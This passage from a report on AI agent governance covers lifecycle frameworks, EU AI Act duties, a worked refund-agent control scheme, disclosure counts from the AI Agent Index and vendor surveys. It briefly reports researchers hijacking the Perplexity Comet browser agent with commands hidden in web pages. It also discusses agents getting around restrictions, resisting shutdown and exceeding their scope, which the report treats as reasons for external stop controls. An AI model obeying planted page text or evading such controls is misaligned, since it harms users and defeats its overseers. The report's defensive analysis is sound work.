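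ISO/IEC 42001, also published in 2023, is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and audits through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Independent bodies can certify that an organisation meets it.

| Stage | IMDA | NIST's framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Judge whether the task suits an agent, limit permissions, test whole tasks, roll out gradually | Describe purpose and context, measure risks, decide whether to go ahead | Assess impacts, verify the system, plan its deployment |
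| Operation | Log actions, set alerts, require approval for sensitive steps | Monitor, allow appeals and overrides, respond to incidents | Monitor, keep event logs, audit the organisation |
| Change | Define triggers and match the review to the risk | Include change management in the monitoring plan | Repeat the risk assessment when significant changes are proposed |
| Retirement | Remove unneeded identities | Have procedures for safe decommissioning | No separate control |

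The two general frameworks contain little guidance on tools or permissions for agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a NIST request for information on agent security. Respondents' most frequent requests included an agent-specific supplement to existing guidance. Anthropic and Microsoft both objected that US federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that causes harm while using legitimate access.

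NIST's work on this is still at an early stage. In August 2025 it proposed sets of security controls for several kinds of AI, including single agents and teams of agents (Campus Technology, *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, 2025). In February 2026 it launched a programme for agents, described in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme supports industry standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. NIST promised to publish guidelines later.

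Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a NIST blog series on agent identity, followed in October. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to limit those attacks. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December. A retailer can use the draft to plan security tests, but it is not a lifecycle framework.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show compliance

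A vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove that its agent would satisfy the high-risk rules, because the certificate concerns the organisation, whereas the AI Act sets requirements for each high-risk system. For example, an auditor can confirm that a software firm has a procedure for assessing bias without checking whether its recruitment agent ranks women fairly.

ISO/IEC 42001 also lets the firm set much of its own tolerance for risk. Under the Act, the firm must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an acceptable level, and an authority can disagree with its judgement. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring a presumption of compliance with the Act, because the standard is not harmonised under it. The EU has its own quality management standard, EN 18286, for that purpose.

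The certificate can still help a retailer choose between vendors. It suggests that somebody is responsible for AI risks and that an outsider has checked the procedures. The retailer should ask which products and departments the certificate covers, then ask for test results on the refund agent itself.

### Codes of conduct, the AI Pact and company rules

Under Article 95 of the AI Act, the AI Office and member states encourage voluntary codes of conduct through which companies apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to other systems. Individual companies and industry associations can write these codes. For example, a code could commit online retailers to logging every refund decision and letting customers appeal to a person.

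Signing a voluntary code does not give a company a presumption of compliance or a CE marking. But under EU consumer law, a company that advertises that it follows the code and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it may be misleading its customers.

The AI Pact is a separate European Commission initiative that invited companies to prepare for the Act before its duties applied. Signatories' core pledges are to adopt an AI governance strategy, identify systems likely to be high-risk, and promote AI literacy among staff. These pledges are not legally binding. For a refund agent, they mean little more than recording why it is not high-risk and training the people who work with it.

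Some model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also publish rules for how their models should behave. Such rules could require a model to accept shutdown, or to fail a task rather than get around a restriction.

If a model provider trains its models to follow such rules, an agent may become easier to stop. But the retailer cannot verify that the model will follow them, and the provider can change them. The retailer therefore still needs a stop control outside the model.

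### A proportionate set of controls for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 refund requests a week. It could sort them by the three questions Dayos used.

| Request | Number per week | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €50, first refund on the order, and the delivery record supports the complaint | 850 | The agent pays, and staff review 50 cases a week |
| €50 to €300, a repeat claim, or any case the agent would refuse | 130 | The agent makes a proposal and a person decides |
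| Over €300, a claim of injury, or a request to pay into a new account | 20 | Staff handle the case without the agent |

If a normal decision takes a person three minutes and a difficult one takes fifteen, handling everything by hand would take 54 hours a week. Under this scheme, staff would spend 6.5 hours on proposals, 5 on difficult cases and 2.5 on the sample, or 14 hours in total.

The retailer should send every refusal to a person for review, because nobody inside the company loses money when the agent pays too little. If it pays too much, the finance department will notice. The reviewer should read the customer's own message, because an agent that misunderstood a complaint will also summarise it wrongly. A meaningful human decision on refusals also makes a dispute under Article 22 of the GDPR less likely.

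The other controls follow the agent's life.

- **Launch.** The retailer names an owner and gives the agent its own account. The payment system, not the agent's instructions, enforces the €50 limit, pays only to the original card and stops at €5,000 a day. At an average of €25, the 850 small refunds come to about €3,000 a day, so the cap leaves room for busy days. A fault that nobody notices over a weekend can then cost at most €10,000.
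- **Tests.** Testers play honest customers, dishonest ones and customers who ask about other people's orders. In one of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel Engineering used seven accounts with different access rights to check whether a property company's agent would reveal restricted information. For the first two weeks, the refund agent only makes proposals.
- **Operation.** The chat window shows the AI notice, explains what the agent can decide and gives a way to reach a person. IMDA recommends all three, while Article 50 requires only the notice. The owner checks daily totals and any sudden change in the share of refusals. If the retailer also runs a fraud agent, someone must decide which agent prevails, because IMDA warns that one may offer refunds that the other blocks.
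- **Change.** Staff rerun 200 invented complaints after any change to the model, the refund policy or a tool. A change to the greeting needs only a quick read.
- **Retirement.** The owner hands over open complaints, revokes the payment key, deletes the agent's memory and keeps the refund records that tax law requires.

The scheme does not fully pass the AEPD's quick test, because the agent still pays small refunds without approval. The retailer can hide names, addresses and card numbers from the agent, but an identifiable customer's order is still personal data. The remaining risk seems acceptable because refunds are limited to €50 and can only go to the original card. A retailer that sells medicines should have a person approve every refund, because an order can reveal an illness.

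### Should the retailer adopt the high-risk controls anyway?

There are good arguments for going further. The high-risk category depends on an agent's purpose, so it is a poor measure of how much damage the agent can do. The agent could also become high-risk later, for example if the retailer lets it decide who may pay in instalments, and the provider would then need documentation and test records that are hard to reconstruct. Good records also help a manufacturer defend against a liability claim. For a vendor that sells both recruitment and refund agents, one process may even be cheaper than two.

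The first argument against voluntarily meeting the high-risk requirements is the amount of work involved. A full quality management system, technical documentation for every requirement and a formal conformity assessment would take a small vendor months. The harmonised standards for much of this work are not final yet, so the vendor might have to do some of it twice. It would get no legal presumption of conformity, and it could not put the Act's CE marking on the agent, because that marking is only for high-risk systems.

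The high-risk requirements also suit the refund agent poorly. They protect health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the agent is most likely to fail by paying small sums to people who aren't owed them or refusing people who are. A payment limit reduces that risk more than a long technical file does, and the money spent on the file could be spent on reviewing refusals.

The case against adopting all the high-risk requirements is stronger for the refund agent. Its provider should adopt the practical measures (risk assessment, logs, human oversight and tests after changes) and leave out the formal assessment, registration and ten-year archive. How far a company should go beyond that depends more on the likely harm than on the legal category. For example, a coding agent that can change a hospital supplier's live systems should have tests and oversight close to the high-risk standard, even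 if the law never requires them.

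## How widely are lifecycle controls used?

Most developers of well-known agents document a way to stop them, but few publish safety tests of the agent itself. In surveys from early 2026, only about a fifth of organisations report a real-time inventory of their agents or a formal process for retiring them. Both kinds of evidence are weak, because developers choose what to publish and firms that sell agent security helped produce the surveys. Nobody appears to have measured how ready organisations are for the high-risk duties since legislators postponed them.

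### How the AI Agent Index chose its products

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of what developers disclose. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, then kept the 30 products that met their criteria on 31 December 2025.

Each product had to work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own in pursuit of a broad goal, change something in its environment and handle loosely worded tasks. It also had to be significant, which meant that many people searched for it or starred its code, its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or its developer had joined certain industry initiatives. Finally, the public had to be able to use it for general tasks without engineering skills.

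The 30 products consist of 12 chat products, such as ChatGPT Agent; 13 platforms on which businesses build agents, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio; and 5 browser agents, such as Perplexity Comet. A specialised product like the recruitment agent would not qualify, nor would an agent that a bank built for its own staff.

Seven of the researchers used public documents to fill in 45 fields per product, including the underlying model, approval steps, stop controls and safety tests. They did not test how any agent behaves. A second person checked every entry. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but Staufer and colleagues received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 products. None of the fields covers how a developer handles a change of model or how a customer retires an agent, so the Index is informative only about launch and operation.

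The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 agents, including some from university research groups, so its percentages do not describe the 30 products in the later edition. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December.

### What developers disclose

| What the developer documents | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
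| Detailed records of its actions, with its reasoning | 10 |
| Isolation from other systems while it works | 9 |
| Stable technical labels and network addresses that identify it to websites | 7 |
| Results of internal safety evaluations | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself | 4 |
| Safety tests by a third party | 3 |

The count of four safety reports is on the high side because it includes Claude Code. The Index's entry for that product cites a section of the report on the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5, and a test of the model alone does not cover the product's tools and permissions. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues count only two products with a dedicated report, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

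Stop functions are the most widely documented control in the table, but four products that can run without supervision have no documented stop option: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A retailer with one faulty refund agent would have to stop the agents that work properly too.

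Monitoring is less consistent. Besides the ten products with detailed records, six show a summary of the agent's reasoning without the tool calls behind it. Such a summary would not have revealed the unread second page in the recruitment example. For many business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

For 21 products, researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI. That figure predates August 2026, when the AI Act's transparency duty began to apply, so some developers have probably changed their products since. Websites also have trouble recognising agents. Six products present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from.

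Across the eight safety fields, 135 of 240 entries are blank. The blank share is 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. A blank entry means the researchers found nothing public. They use a different label where they could confirm that a control does not exist. HubSpot, for instance, names the company that did penetration testing on its Breeze agents but does not publish the results. It may show them to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, but a small employer comparing products before buying would still have little information.

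A published policy does not prove that a company follows it. Perplexity publishes the labels its web crawlers use, but the internet company Cloudflare reported finding undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic labels and got around websites' blocks.

### What outsiders have tested

Security researchers have tested some of these products without the developers' help. In 2025 they found several ways to hijack Perplexity Comet, including putting text on web pages that the browser agent could carry out as commands. Staufer and colleagues list known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of the 30 products. The other 22 are not necessarily safer, because researchers tend to examine popular products and may not have looked at the rest.

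Finding a weakness also doesn't show that a control works. The two best experiments on whether controls work, both mentioned earlier in connection with human oversight, are Anthropic's test of whether people refuse dangerous commands and the study in which a safety lead improved a team of agents. Both compared results with and without a particular control. No comparable experiment appears to exist for inventories, named owners or retirement procedures.

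A test of whether ownership works would not be hard to run. A company could create twenty harmless test accounts for agents that do not exist, put half of them in departments with a named owner for each agent, and record how long each account stays open. This would give better evidence than another survey that asks whether companies assign owners to their agents.

### What organisations say about their own agents

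The most detailed recent survey comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes security practices. It collected 418 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance analysed the answers.

In the survey, 82% of respondents reported discovering previously unknown AI agents in the past year. The announcement's headline is that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments", but a company that found three forgotten agents in March and registered them would count towards that figure even though its inventory was working. The 68% of respondents who were highly confident that they could see their agents may therefore have been right, although the Alliance implies otherwise. At least half of all respondents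 must have given both answers, and some may have been confident because they had just searched.

The Alliance has also run surveys with other vendors. One, with the identity company Strata, asked about inventories and the tracing of agents' actions. The table combines its results with those of the Token survey.

| Control | Respondents who report it | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Clear guardrails that define an agent's limits | 66% | Token |
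| Human review of higher-risk actions, with low-risk tasks left to the agent | 53% | Token |
| Ability to trace agents' actions to a person or system in all environments | 28% | Strata |
| Real-time registry or inventory of agents | 21% | Strata |
| Formal process for decommissioning agents | 21% | Token |
| Automatic block when an agent exceeds its scope | 11% | Token |

The first and last rows suggest that an organisation can have a policy without a working control to enforce it. Two-thirds of respondents say their organisation has defined limits for its agents, but only one in nine says that software blocks an agent that crosses them. More often, such an action needs a person's approval (38%) or is logged (24%), though logging can't prevent a mistake the way approval can.

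Both partners sell products that address these gaps, so they benefit when the figures look bad. The respondents were also not a random sample of companies. The decommissioning figure is more credible than most, because whether a formal process exists is a yes-or-no question and respondents had little reason to deny having one. Even if the true share of organisations with such a process were twice as high, most would have no formal way to prevent the abandoned agents described earlier. The Token announcement includes no figures for named owners or agent incident plans, and good data on either seem to be missing.

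Figures on incidents vary more. In the Token survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one "AI agent-related" incident in the past year. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, which the agent-security company Zenity commissioned, 47% reported a *security* incident involving an agent. That survey sampled 445 IT and security professionals, according to Zenity (2026). The difference in wording may explain part of the gap, since a refund agent that pays the wrong customer might count in the first survey but not the second.

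The Token survey also found that all respondents who had incidents reported some material effect on the business. That is surprising, since most organisations have plenty of minor faults. Respondents may have counted only the harmful ones.

Surveys like these also cannot easily show whether controls prevent incidents. An organisation with good logs notices more of what goes wrong, so it may report more incidents than one that keeps no logs. In the Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's. Some of them have probably blamed an employee for an incident that an agent caused.

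### Preparation for the high-risk duties

The best official evidence on preparation predates the postponement. In September 2025 the Commission surveyed companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary pledge to prepare early, and received 44 responses. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), 75% named unclear requirements and a lack of guidance as a challenge, and 52.5% named late standards. The respondents were volunteers with an interest in the Act, so the average company was probably less prepared. The survey did not ask which duties companies could already meet.

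In a separate Commission panel of small and medium-sized businesses, the most common difficulty, at 30%, was not knowing whether the Act covered them or which rules applied. The draft classification guidelines of May 2026 should have helped with this, at least for products with one fixed purpose.

The date matters to banks because assessing individuals' creditworthiness is a high-risk use. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported in June that banks were relieved by the delay, and noted that chatbots would still have to meet the transparency rules from August. Their relief is weak evidence that they were unready, because a bank that had finished most of its work might also welcome the chance to check it against final standards.

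It is unclear whether companies have used the extra time. Before the postponement, consumer groups and some standards bodies argued against slowing down because delay could discourage companies from investing in compliance. Others argued that companies could not prepare efficiently for requirements that had not yet been worked out in detail. Both effects are plausible, and a survey repeated before and after June 2026 could have shown which was larger. Companies have since had the new quality management standard to work from, so continued delay on quality management is harder to justify.

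### What compliance costs per system

Estimates of the cost of one high-risk system range from under €15,000 to €600,000, mainly because they include different costs. The lower figures come from the European Commission's preparatory work for the Act. The cost table in its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives costs per application. CEPS (2021), a think tank that worked on the supporting study, gives the cost of a company-wide quality management system.

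| Item | One-off cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements, per system | €6,000–7,000 | €5,000–8,000 |
| Verifying compliance, per system | €3,000–7,500 | None listed |
| New quality management system, per company | €193,000–330,000 | €71,400 |

If the software firm already has a suitable quality management system, its recruitment agent would cost €9,000 to €14,500 at first and €5,000 to €8,000 a year after that. If it has none, the amount in the third row makes up most of the cost. CEPS stresses that only companies starting from nothing pay that amount in full, and that later products cost less.

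Critics of the Act added a year's maintenance to the top of that range to get €400,000 for a single product. Tech Monitor quoted a reply that this was a "truly exceptional case", since most of the companies concerned already have such systems under product-safety law. That is a good answer for makers of medical devices, but less convincing for a ten-person firm that sells recruitment software, because no product-safety law has required it to build one. The amended Act lets smaller companies use simpler procedures, which should reduce the cost.

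The highest figure comes from industry. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) gives initial costs of up to €319,000 for a small or medium-sized company, which it attributes to the Commission, and €600,000 with certification and staff. The €600,000 figure is based on a 2025 study for the German AI Association and includes more than €200,000 for outside certification, which the recruitment agent does not need. Dedicated compliance staff, at about €100,000 a year, are a more realistic expense. The association (KIBV, 2026) also quotes a mid-sized industrial AI company that spent "enormous resources" on staff and consultants without improving its product. These accounts show that some firms find preparation expensive, but they do not establish a typical cost.

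The Commission's later estimate of how much missing standards would add to costs is also shaky. It puts the average increase at 34%, based on answers from AI Pact signatories. But 40% of respondents gave no figure, and the average is 34% only if they are counted as expecting no increase. Without them, it would be about 57%. The percentages also suggest that only 15 or 30 companies answered the question.

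All these figures are forecasts or lobbying estimates, because no provider has yet had to take an agent through the full high-risk procedure. The 2021 per-system figures also predate today's agents. A firm that replaces its agent's model twice a year and repeats its tests each time could easily spend more per year than the €5,000 to €8,000 in the Commission's table.
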